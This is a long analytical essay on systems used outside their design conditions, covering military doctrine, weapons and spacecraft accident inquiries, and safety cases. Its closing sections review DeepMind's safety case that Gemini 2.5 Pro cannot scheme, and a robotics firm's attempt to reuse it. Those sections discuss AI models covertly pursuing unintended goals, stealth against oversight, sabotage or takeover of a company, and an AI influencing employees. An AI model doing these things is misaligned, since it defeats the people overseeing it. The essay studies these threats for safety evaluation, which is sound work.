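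In 1968 the Navy asked Captain Frank Ault to find out why its missiles were doing so badly. His report, issued in January 1969, covered almost 600 missiles fired by Navy and Air Force crews in about 360 engagements, with roughly one kill for every ten attempts to fire. He traced the problem through design, manufacture, storage aboard ship, maintenance and training. One of his recommendations led the Navy to set up its Fighter Weapons School, known as Topgun, in March 1969.

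The bombing of the North largely stopped in late 1968, and the air war resumed on a large scale in 1972. Benjamin Lambeth, in *The Transformation of American Air Power* (2000), gives the Navy's exchange ratio (enemy aircraft shot down for each of its own lost in air combat) as 2.42 to one before the pause and 12.5 to one after it. The Air Force had not set up a similar school, and its ratio got worse for a time when the fighting resumed. The two services flew versions of the same fighter against the same enemy air force in the same years, so the Air Force serves as a rough control group. The Navy's Phantoms still had no built-in gun, while many Air Force Phantoms now did, so the missing gun, though often blamed, cannot be the main explanation.

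The Air Force is only a rough control group, though. The Navy also improved its missiles and the way its crews handled them, as Ault had recommended. It flew mostly near the coast, where a radar ship could warn its pilots, while the Air Force went further inland and met more of the enemy's newer MiG-21s. The numbers are also small. The Navy's ratio of 12.5 to one comes from 25 victories and two losses, and two more losses would have cut it in half. Training probably made a large difference, since the gap between the services is wide and Ault had found a specific fault that training could correct, but the ratios alone don't show how much of the improvement came from Topgun.

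Mark Clodfelter makes a related argument about the whole bombing campaign in *The Limits of Air Power* (1989). American airmen had learned to defeat an industrial country by destroying its factories, fuel and transport. From 1965 to 1968 this approach did little to stop the war in the South, where communist forces fought infrequently and needed few outside supplies. In 1972 North Vietnam invaded with tanks and heavy artillery, which use a lot of fuel and ammunition, and similar bombing hurt it far more. The air force also had better weapons in 1972, including guided bombs, and Nixon had smaller political aims than Johnson. Even so, the comparison is useful because the enemy moved towards the kind of war the airmen had expected, and their results improved.

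### Two diagnoses of one army

Historians agree much less about the war on the ground. Andrew Krepinevich, then an Army officer, argued in *The Army and Vietnam* (1986) that the Army followed an "Army Concept", which combined a focus on conventional war with heavy use of firepower to save American lives. That suited a war in Europe, but in Vietnam it led commanders to chase large enemy units through thinly populated country while guerrillas kept their hold on the villages, where most people lived.

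From 1961, Kennedy pressed the Army to prepare for guerrilla war. Krepinevich reports that its chief of staff, General George Decker, assured him that "any good soldier can handle guerrillas", which is the lesser-included-case argument. Bacevich describes how the Army's journals soon filled with articles on guerrillas, and the Army also created new kinds of units. Krepinevich thinks most of this changed the Army's vocabulary but not how it fought. As evidence that another way existed, he points to the Marines' Combined Action Platoons, in which a squad of Marines lived in a village alongside the local militia. The programme stayed small throughout the war.

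Colonel Harry Summers had reached almost the opposite conclusion in *On Strategy* (1982). He thought the Army had paid too much attention to guerrillas, whom he saw as a screen for North Vietnam's regular army. That army finally won the war in 1975 with a conventional invasion led by tanks. Summers thought the US Army, a conventional force, failed because its leaders never gave it a proper conventional task. He argued that the United States should have used its regular forces to seal South Vietnam off from the North, along a line running west through Laos, and left the guerrillas to the South Vietnamese.

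In early 1969 the new Nixon administration used National Security Study Memorandum 1 to ask government agencies a long list of questions about the war. According to the summary of their replies, the enemy chose the time and place of about three-quarters of the battles. Fewer than 1% of nearly two million small-unit operations in the previous two years had led to contact with the enemy. American commanders were trying to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam could replace them, but an enemy that decides when to fight can keep its losses to a level it can bear. These figures count against the Army's strategy. They don't show whether Krepinevich or Summers is right, because the enemy could avoid battle both by hiding among villagers, which Krepinevich stresses, and by withdrawing across a border, which Summers stresses.

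Dale Andrade, a historian with the US Army's Center of Military History, argued in a 2008 article, *Westmoreland Was Right*, that the Army faced guerrillas and large regular units together and could not ignore either. A regiment could easily have defeated soldiers spread out in small groups to protect villages, but massing them to fight regiments left the villages exposed. This seems the most persuasive of the three accounts, and it weakens the simple story that an army built for war in Europe was fighting the wrong war, since part of the war did resemble what the Army had trained for. Krepinevich and Summers both play down the possibility that no American doctrine could have made up for a weak government in Saigon and an opponent willing to fight for decades.

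### A doctrine that transferred

After Vietnam the Army turned back to Europe. Its 1982 manual, revised in 1986, set out a doctrine called AirLand Battle for stopping a Soviet invasion of West Germany. Soviet armies planned to attack in successive waves. American ground forces would fight the first wave while aircraft, rockets and helicopters struck the later ones far behind the front, and commanders would look for chances to counter-attack instead of waiting for orders. In 1986 Bacevich listed AirLand Battle with counterinsurgency and several other ideas that the Army had adopted and dropped since the 1950s, and he thought such frequent changes disoriented it.

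Five years later the Army used it in the desert against Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait in August 1990. In February 1991, after 38 days of air attack, American and allied forces drove around the western end of the Iraqi defences and defeated the Iraqi army in about a hundred hours. Stephen Biddle, in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), counts 240 deaths on the winning side out of some 795,000 troops, or fewer than one in 3,000. He calculates that this was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the 1967 war, which was also a one-sided victory.

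The military problem was the same despite the very different setting. Iraq had a large armoured army, much of it with Soviet equipment, that fought in the open and depended on supply roads. The American VII Corps, which made the main attack, had come largely from Germany, and had trained for years against that kind of opponent. Other units had practised at the Army's National Training Center in the Mojave Desert against a resident force that imitated Soviet tactics. The manual described how to fight an armoured enemy in depth and was not tied to German terrain. In the previous section's terms, the smaller war required the same steps as the larger one, and the forces could be used in it.

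Most of the differences also made the job easier. Iraq had no ally that could replace its losses, its air force hardly fought, and it left the Americans more than five months to unload at Saudi ports. A Soviet attack might have given them days. Success in the Gulf is little evidence that AirLand Battle would have worked in Germany, because Iraq was a weaker enemy of the same kind as the Soviet Union.

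Some explanations of the victory credit the air campaign rather than the doctrine, since bombing had cut off and demoralised many Iraqi units before the ground attack began. Others credit American technology, such as tank sights that could see through smoke and darkness. Biddle finds each too simple, because some Iraqi armoured units survived the bombing and fought back but still lost almost completely, and US Marines in older tanks also took few losses. He argues that new technology let skilled American crews exploit Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions. Against a more skilful enemy, the same weapons might have achieved much less. If he is right, the doctrine contributed through the training the Army built around it, and its success depended on how badly the Iraqis fought. Some equipment also did badly in the Gulf when its conditions of use changed, and the best-known example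 is the Patriot missile.

In a later war against the same country, the success extended only to the invasion. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003, then faced an insurgency for which they had prepared very little. When the Army and Marine Corps issued a new counterinsurgency manual in December 2006, they noted in its foreword that the Army had last published a manual devoted to the subject 20 years earlier.

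### Small operations after the Cold War

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Defense Department needed a new way to decide how large its forces should be. In the *Report on the Bottom-Up Review* (1993), Defense Secretary Les Aspin sized them to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time, with Iraq and North Korea as the model enemies. He also expected peacekeeping and small interventions, but judged that the troops for these could largely come from the forces for the two wars, given suitable training. He acknowledged that the country could not fight both wars and run a sizeable peace operation at once.

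The small operations of the 1990s turned out to be long and frequent. American aircraft patrolled over Iraq for more than a decade, and troops went to Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia and Kosovo. Combat patrols and heavy trucks had already been found to suit relief work badly, and reviewers now found a second problem, a shortage of available units. Peace operations needed many military police, civil affairs specialists and radar aircraft, but the services had few of these because they had prepared for two large wars, which called mostly for other things. The same few units therefore deployed repeatedly.

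Peacekeeping, in turn, left the Army less ready for major wars. In November 1999 the Army gave two of its ten active divisions its lowest readiness rating because both had troops in the Balkans and could not have withdrawn, retrained and reached a major war on the planned timetable. The problem was that planners had counted the same troops for both missions, not that the soldiers had forgotten how to fight.

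Eric Larson, David Orletsky and Kristin Leuschner examined three of the department's post-Cold War reviews in *Defense Planning in a Decade of Change* (2001), a RAND study. They found a growing gap between strategy, forces and funding, and that planners had not properly allowed for the demands of smaller operations. In its 2001 review, the department explicitly included smaller operations when it set the size of its forces, as part of a shift to what it called capabilities-based planning. Aspin's approach still had some merit. Forces sized for two wars did carry out a decade of small operations, though this wore them down and reduced their readiness, and a separate force for each would have cost more and might have stood idle.

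### Why failures fill the histories

All these cases come from one country, and they are not a representative sample, because people tend to investigate failures. The Navy commissioned Ault because its pilots were missing their targets, and Krepinevich and Summers wrote because the United States had lost. Forces that prepared for the wrong war are easy to find in the literature, but few people had reason to study forces that prepared for one war and coped well enough with another. The cases above therefore can't show how often preparation carries over, and even a much longer list would over-represent failures.

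Hindsight also affects how historians compare the expected war with the real one, because they can easily find differences to explain a defeat or similarities to explain a victory. If the Gulf campaign had gone badly, someone would have blamed the army's training for fighting in German forests. A fairer test would be to record before a war which parts of a force's preparation should carry over and which should not, and to check afterwards. Collins and DePuy came close to doing this in 1959, but their arguments could not be checked because the war they were debating, with the Soviet Union, never took place.

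Some successful transfers are so familiar that people hardly notice them. Boeing built the B-52 in the 1950s to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union. It has never done that, but it dropped conventional bombs in Vietnam from 1965 and on Iraqi troops in 1991. Historians dispute how much the bombing of Vietnam achieved, but few ask why an aircraft designed for one war could be used in others.

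## What do accident investigations show about systems used outside their design conditions?

Accident investigators can often work out why a machine failed by redoing its computer's calculations or running the same software again. A missile battery, a rocket and a patrol aircraft all failed after people changed how they used them or their parts. The Fukushima nuclear plant is a useful contrast because it failed while doing its ordinary job.

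### Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire at the missile. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress, traced the failure to the battery's computer.

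The Patriot's designers had expected crews to use it in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 mph. They expected each crew to run the system for only a few hours in one place and then move to avoid detection. Engineers later began adapting it for short-range ballistic missiles, but nobody had used it against Scuds, which fly at about 3,750 mph. In the Gulf, crews kept their batteries in fixed positions, and the one at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

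When a Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be at the next radar pulse. It then looks only inside a small area around that point, called the range gate. To make the prediction it needs the time. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, one tenth is an endless fraction, as one third is in decimals. The computer could store only 24 bits of it and dropped the rest. In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the computer scientist Robert Skeel works out that the stored value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Each tick of the clock therefore lost

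0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ seconds.

There are 3.6 million ticks in 100 hours, so by then the clock was wrong by

3,600,000 × 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud covers several hundred metres in that time. GAO gives these figures for how far the range gate moved:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
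| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. On that reckoning the battery had been useless against Scuds for more than three days. (The distances in the table imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres a second, somewhat faster than 3,750 mph. At the slower speed the final shift would be about 575 metres, which is still far too much.)

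Skeel found this explanation incomplete. To track a missile, the computer needs the time between two pulses. If both readings are slow by nearly the same amount, subtracting one from the other nearly removes the error. He found that engineers had added a more accurate time conversion to help the Patriot cope with fast ballistic missiles, but not in all of the roughly half a dozen places where the program needed it. The software was now subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the full 0.34 seconds remained. The rounding error had been in the program for about 20 years, and it became dangerous when engineers partly adapted the software to a new target and crews then left it running for days.

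On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. At that rate the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours, but officials did not calculate this because they assumed that other crews were not running their batteries for eight hours or more at a time. They released a software correction on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, the crew could have reset the clock by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, but nobody had told them how often to do it.

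### Ariane 5, 1996

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began, broke up and exploded. The mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions reported for the inquiry board six weeks later in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

The engineers of Ariane 5 reused the motion-measuring unit from the earlier Ariane 4. Part of the unit's software aligned the instruments before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the countdown could restart quickly after a late halt. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

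This leftover function calculated a number related to the rocket's sideways speed and stored it as a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number never came near that limit. Ariane 5 gained sideways speed about five times as fast, and about 37 seconds into the sequence the number became too large. The processor stopped with an error. The backup unit ran the same software on the same motion and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's error codes as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

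The Ariane 4 engineers had examined seven conversions of this kind, protected four, and deliberately left three unprotected to save processing time. They believed, correctly for Ariane 4, that those three values could not go out of range. They had also chosen to shut a unit down after an error because they had random hardware faults in mind, which rarely affect two units at once. A second unit running the same software does not protect against a mistaken assumption, because both copies contain it.

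The tests missed the problem because nobody ran the unit on the Ariane 5 trajectory, which the specification given to the supplier had left out. In simulations of the whole rocket, engineers used imitation outputs in place of the real units, partly because those units had already passed their own tests. After the accident, investigators fed the actual trajectory into the software and reproduced the failure, which showed that such a test would have caught the fault. Some safety standards now require suppliers of reusable parts to state the operating conditions they assumed.

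### Nimrod XV230, 2006

The RAF's Nimrod patrol aircraft, developed from the Comet airliner, entered service in 1969 and took on fuel only on the ground. During the Falklands War it needed to fly further, so on 13 April 1982 the Ministry of Defence asked how quickly engineers could fit equipment for refuelling in the air. A converted Nimrod flew two weeks later, and the system was fully cleared on 30 April (Avro Heritage Museum, *Falklands Crisis 1982 (1)*). Using this system, one Nimrod stayed on patrol for 19 hours (Brice, 2022, RAF Museum). British Aerospace fitted a permanent version in about 1989.

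On 2 September 2006, the aircraft Nimrod XV230 finished refuelling over Helmand in Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds the crew had a fire warning, and about six minutes later the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2013) told an oil industry conference that the fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's investigation of the loss for the government, blamed three design flaws. A pipe carrying very hot air between the engines, fitted in about 1969, ran through a bay where fuel could collect. An addition to the pipe in about 1979 increased the danger, and the permanent refuelling equipment fitted in 1989 gave fuel another way into the bay. Haddon-Cave did not count the hurried wartime version of that equipment among the flaws. He thought it most likely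 that a tank had overflowed during refuelling and that the pipe had set the fuel alight.

Haddon-Cave's second most likely explanation was a leak from a fuel coupling, which could have happened on a Nimrod that never refuelled in flight. So the change of use probably caused the accident, but may not have. Investigators had little time at the crash site because enemy forces were nearby, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. The coroner reached a different conclusion about the fuel, which Haddon-Cave rejected as unlikely and contrary to the evidence.

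The Nimrod had a recent safety case. BAE Systems did most of the work between 2001 and 2004, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team completed it in 2005. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review's figures, which Pennington quotes in *Normalisation of Deviance*. The review's executive summary says the people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But no Nimrod could refuel in the air for the first 13 years in service, so those years provided no evidence about the risk of a fire caused by refuelling.

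BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "unclassified". The fatal hazard, a fire started by the hot-air pipe, was in both groups. At the handover meetings in 2004, the company deliberately did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. The ministry's team then rated the fire hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. In November 2004 the hot-air pipe burst in another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

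Aircrews had been refuelling the Nimrod in the air for about 20 years when its safety case was written. The people writing it needed to find out how crews were flying the aircraft, rather than predict a change of use. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew that it existed.

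### Fukushima and the design basis

A nuclear plant's design basis is the set of conditions it must withstand. These include accidents inside the plant, such as a burst pipe, and outside events, such as an earthquake or flood of a stated size. A plant can meet every requirement in its design basis and still fail if a larger event occurs.

On 11 March 2011, the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on the coast of Japan was producing electricity, as it had since 1971. Its operator, TEPCO, had most recently estimated that the plant needed to withstand a tsunami of up to about six metres. A magnitude 9 earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the emergency diesel generators started as intended. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami some 14 metres high flooded the site, including the low-lying rooms that held most of the generators and switchboards. All but one of the generators stopped working, and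 without power for cooling, three reactor cores melted.

At Fukushima, the description of the plant's surroundings had been wrong from the start, whereas with the Patriot and the Nimrod people had changed the use. There had been a warning here too. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but managers considered the figure too speculative to act on and asked for more study. Under Japanese safety guidance, designers also did not have to plan for a long loss of all mains and generator power, on the assumption that somebody would restore it. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made.

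A higher sea wall would have protected the plant from that tsunami, but not from other causes of a long power cut. In 2012 the American nuclear industry, under orders from its regulator, adopted a broader approach called FLEX. Its planners assume that a plant has lost its mains power, its generators and its usual source of cooling water, whatever the cause. They then work out how staff would keep the reactor core and spent fuel cool and the containment building intact. Staff would first use whatever still works, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps, then connect portable pumps and generators kept on the site, and later receive more equipment from national depots in Memphis and Phoenix.

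Some evidence for this approach comes from Japan. The same tsunami flooded Fukushima Daini, a second plant about 12 kilometres away, which kept one outside power line. Workers there laid about nine kilometres of cable by hand, replaced damaged motors and cooled all four reactors before any core melted. The cable would have been just as useful after a fire or a storm. This evidence is limited, though, because it comes from a single plant where a power supply happened to survive.

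Plants using FLEX still have to think about particular disasters, because the equipment must be stored where a flood or earthquake won't destroy it and where staff can reach it. The approach also depends on having time. People at a nuclear plant may have hours to restore cooling, but the Nimrod's crew had six minutes, and Ariane 5 was destroyed within about three seconds of losing its guidance. The Patriot crew had plenty of time, and regular restarts would have restored tracking even if nobody had understood the rounding error.

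### Do safety cases encourage people to confirm what they believe?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the trouble with the Nimrod safety case goes beyond one badly run project. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Anyone told to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to think so. She set out her argument against safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In a later post to a mailing list for safety engineers, she added that reviewers have the same bias as the authors.

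Leveson prefers detailed rules based on past accidents. In her view, such rules prevent bias because a company that has to follow a set process does not choose which facts to show the regulator (Leveson, 2014).

Haddon-Cave largely agreed with her description of the problem. He called many military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies", because their writers argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. But he wanted to keep safety cases, and recommended renaming them "risk cases", giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major part in writing them, and no longer outsourcing the work. He also endorsed advice from engineers at the University of York to argue that "the risks are controlled", because that wording leads people to ask which risks are controlled and how.

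Safety-case practitioners accept part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. They add that one could question the effectiveness of most safety activities in the same way. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) proposes that safety-case writers also examine why a system might be unsafe. Some AI safety cases list defeaters for this purpose. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

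Leveson's diagnosis is more convincing than her remedy, at least where the use has changed. Rules drawn from past accidents are weakest when the use is new. Rules written for Ariane 4, for example, would not have covered Ariane 5's trajectory. The people who write the rules can also build in a comfortable assumption, as the Japanese guidance on power cuts shows.

She also argues from accident rates. She wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson, reviewing her paper in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, called this statement bold. Offshore drilling is dangerous under any kind of regulation, so comparing it with safer industries can't settle the matter. That would require comparing similar oil platforms under the two systems.

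### What can an inquiry establish?

Investigators are more reliable on the physical causes of an accident than on what would have prevented it. Anyone can check the Patriot arithmetic, and the Ariane board reproduced the failure. But Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so the soldiers at Dhahran might have died even if the clock had been right. Haddon-Cave wrote without qualification that a careful safety case would have saved XV230. That is plausible, since the fatal hazard was already on the list, but somebody would still have had to act on it.

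Hindsight makes such judgements harder, because members of an inquiry always know how the events ended. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who knew an ending rated it as more likely than the others did, and they did not realise how much knowing it had affected them.

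One protection against hindsight is to rely on records from before the accident. This evidence is strong for the Patriot case, because the Army already had the Israeli data and needed only one line of arithmetic to interpret it. It is more mixed for Nimrod. The fire hazard was recorded as open, but so were 40% of the hazards, so the label did not make it stand out. For Ariane 5, the engineers knew the new trajectory, but the inquiry found no earlier warning as specific as the Israeli measurements.

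Like the military histories, these investigations don't show how often a change of use ends badly. Nimrods had been able to refuel in the air for 24 years before XV230 was lost. Calculating an accident rate would also require knowing how many times they had done so and how often fuel had overflowed without catching fire.

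## What have outside reviewers found in AI safety cases?

Unlike an accident inquiry, an outside review of a safety case can take place before anything has failed, but the reviewers then have only the argument and its evidence to examine. Six people with backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning reviewed a case that Google DeepMind had published, and reported the results in April 2026 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Most of their findings about the model's use concern what DeepMind left unstated about where and how people would use it.

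### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind's researchers published the case in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the company's large language models. It concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Its top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm when used inside the company, even if it had such goals. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a model with unintended goals would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is, where it is running and who is checking its work.
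2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests of them.

If harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, DeepMind only has to show that the model lacks one of them. It offered evidence that the model lacked both, from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require finding out what the model's goals are, which is much harder.

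The first step depends on comparing an AI model with employees. DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. If the company oversees the model at least as closely as its staff, and the model resembles a person in the ways that matter, the model would also need exceptional stealth to do either.

The reviewers found the argument clearly presented and the tests thoughtful, and they commended DeepMind for releasing the tests to other researchers. They also thought the work was more open about its weak points than most public justifications for releasing a model.

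### The search for defeaters

Each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months, and together they spent about four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

They used Assurance 2.0, a method that the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield (one of the six) and John Rushby set out in 2021. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the case's conclusion. Reviewers therefore spend much of their time looking for defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, such as counter-examples, or reasons to doubt the support for it. The case's writers must then answer each defeater, change the argument, or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

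Two of the reviewers each took one branch of DeepMind's argument, questioned every claim and every step between claims, and then criticised each other's work. They linked each objection to the claim it threatened and often suggested a remedy. For example, they objected that the top claim covers any severe harm from a model with unintended goals, while the evidence concerns only harm through scheming. DeepMind could fix this by narrowing the claim or adding arguments about the other routes to harm.

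The finished list has 20 entries, and DeepMind had already raised half of them. For instance, it had acknowledged that companies might oversee AI less strictly than people to save money. DeepMind still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that it had not estimated the risk that remained from these doubts or explained why that risk was acceptable.

### Which system, used where?

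DeepMind wrote that its case applied to "internal deployment", but did not define the term. The reviewers could not tell whether it meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android, Chrome and Gmail. The effects of an error could differ enormously between a research team's experiment and an Android update. DeepMind also did not specify which teams would use the model, what work they would use it for, or who would check that work.

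It also left "severe harm" undefined. In another paper, DeepMind researchers had described severe harms as incidents large enough to "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a specific threshold, so they drew on a New York law and British government guidance and chose losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

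A third omission was a description of the system itself. A company usually combines a language model with instructions, memory, tools, permissions, monitoring software and people who approve or stop its actions. The reviewers drew up their own description with eleven such components, and judged that DeepMind had tested only one of them, the model itself. This matters because the other components can supply what the model lacks. For example, a model that cannot work out where it is running may be given that information in its instructions.

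DeepMind said that the case covered the model's immediate successors for four months, but did not tie this limit to any measurable sign that the case no longer held. This worried the reviewers because the case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are trying to improve some of them. Understanding its situation better makes a model a better assistant, and planning helps with honest work as well as with stealth.

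Finally, some risks did not clearly fit DeepMind's safety framework, which covers misuse by people, automated AI research, and models with unintended goals. The reviewers could not find where it would put a person misusing a model that also had goals of its own. The framework also did not cover ordinary mistakes or harm from interactions among many AI agents, although DeepMind's researchers had discussed both elsewhere.

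For someone who wants to reuse the argument, some of these gaps are harder to close than others. One sentence could clarify whether "internal" includes the Android team, but extending the claim to a model with memory and tools would take new tests.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

One of DeepMind's supporting claims was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers answered with two expensive mistakes.

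On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An estimate cited by the reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In each case, someone had access to a system where one change could have enormous effects, and the ordinary controls did not stop that change, so causing the damage took no exceptional covert skill.

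CrowdStrike is the better counter-example, because Knight's loss, though ruinous for the firm, was less than half of the $1 billion the reviewers had set as the threshold for severe harm. Still, one good counter-example is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen.

The two incidents leave open whether deliberate sabotage usually requires great stealth, so DeepMind could still defend that narrower claim. Both incidents were accidents, and a saboteur may need to hide a harmful change for a long time, while an engineer who doesn't know a change is harmful has no reason to hide it. Two incidents also don't show how often ordinary controls fail, since companies install huge numbers of software updates without a disaster. DeepMind's text was also more cautious than its diagram, and called the model "almost certainly incapable" of such harm.

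The reviewers' findings weaken the claim that a model without stealth is safe to use. DeepMind built its safety case around the threat of a model with hidden goals. If staff gave the same model permission to change important software, it could cause an outage by mistake, and its poor stealth scores would be irrelevant. The reviewers list mundane unreliability among the possible causes of severe harm.

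### How much did the tests support?

The reviewers also asked how strongly DeepMind's test results supported its conclusions. For a claim C and a piece of evidence E, the usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

P(E if C is true) / P(E if C is false)

An invented example shows how the same test result can support a narrow claim well and a broad one poorly. Suppose a model that lacks situational awareness would fail the tests 95% of the time, while a model that could reliably do these particular tasks would fail only 10% of the time. Failure then supports the narrow claim that the model can't do these tasks by 9.5 to one. But a model with a kind of situational awareness that the tests hardly cover might fail 60% of the time, so failure supports the broad claim that the model lacks situational awareness by only about 1.6 to one. Someone who began with even odds on each claim would end up about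 90% sure of the narrow one and 61% sure of the broad one.

The reviewers declined to publish their own numbers because any figures would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that the results gave moderate support to the narrow claims about both abilities and weak support to the broad ones.

For situational awareness, their main reason was that the eleven tests were less varied than they looked. In nine of them, the model had to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Most of the tests took place in a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up over many sessions with a stored memory. A model could also fail because it used tools poorly or gave up too soon. If so, better software around the model might fix this without any change to the model.

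The two halves of the evidence also shared a weakness, because DeepMind tested both abilities with artificial tasks that stood in for real work. If such tasks are a poor guide to real work, both results become less reliable, much as Ariane 5's two guidance units failed together.

### A robotics firm tries to reuse the case

Four months after the review, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* described a team's attempt to use DeepMind's argument in a different setting. The team invented a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots to work alongside people in car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to help write the robots' software. For 12 weeks, four participants played the firm's safety experts and decision-makers. They hoped to use DeepMind's safety case as a ready-made component of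 their own safety case, as engineers in other industries do with the safety documents for parts they buy.

The change of use altered nearly every condition in the original case:

| | DeepMind's case | RobotCorp's need |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Inside Google, under its oversight | A robotics firm with its own staff and procedures |
| Unacceptable harm | "Severe", undefined; over $1 billion on the reviewers' reading | Over $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty |
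| System | Mainly the model alone | A coding agent with set software and permissions |
| Period | Immediate successors, for four months | Three months, with new checks after any change to the agent |

The first obstacle was the assumption about oversight. DeepMind could assume that Google had good procedures and would apply them, but a customer who buys the model doesn't get Google's managers, reviewers or security teams. The team concluded that DeepMind's inability argument was really a control argument, because it depended on people and procedures outside the model.

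The team tried replacing Google's oversight with RobotCorp's and keeping the rest of the argument, but then withdrew the assumption that oversight would work as well on an AI as on employees. Nobody had quantified that assumption, so no measurement could show whether it was right. They instead proposed a claim that RobotCorp could test, about the share of deliberately planted harmful changes its checks would catch without too many false alarms.

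The difference in harm was just as much of a problem. Under the reviewers' definition, an accident that cost $50 million and killed two factory workers would not count as severe, so DeepMind's case would give RobotCorp no assurance about it.

The team also examined whether four simplifications in DeepMind's argument were close enough to the truth for RobotCorp's purposes. These included treating human stealth as equivalent to AI stealth, and treating a model without stealth and situational awareness as unable to cause unacceptable harm. The team accepted none of them. It had replaced the one about oversight, and it recorded the other three as defeaters because the evidence for them was too weak.

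In the end the team restricted the agent to the firm's product developers and postponed the decision on whether to put it into service. They would first decide whether to pay for further safeguards and evidence. They also recommended that AI developers supply safety cases designed for customers to reuse.

The RobotCorp team had read a detailed criticism of DeepMind's boundaries but still had trouble drawing their own, and their draft had gaps, some of them familiar. They set a limit of one in 10,000 on the chance of unacceptable harm over three months, but did not explain where the figure came from. They divided it equally between harm with and without human malice, then divided the second half equally between scheming and mistakes, which left one in 40,000 for scheming. They left malice and mistakes to other safety cases, which they did not write. They planned to count a harm with several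 causes under the main one, but had not tried this rule on mixed cases. When they compared their draft with official British guidance on insider threats, they were surprised to find that they had overlooked the possibility of an AI influencing employees or helping an outsider gain access.

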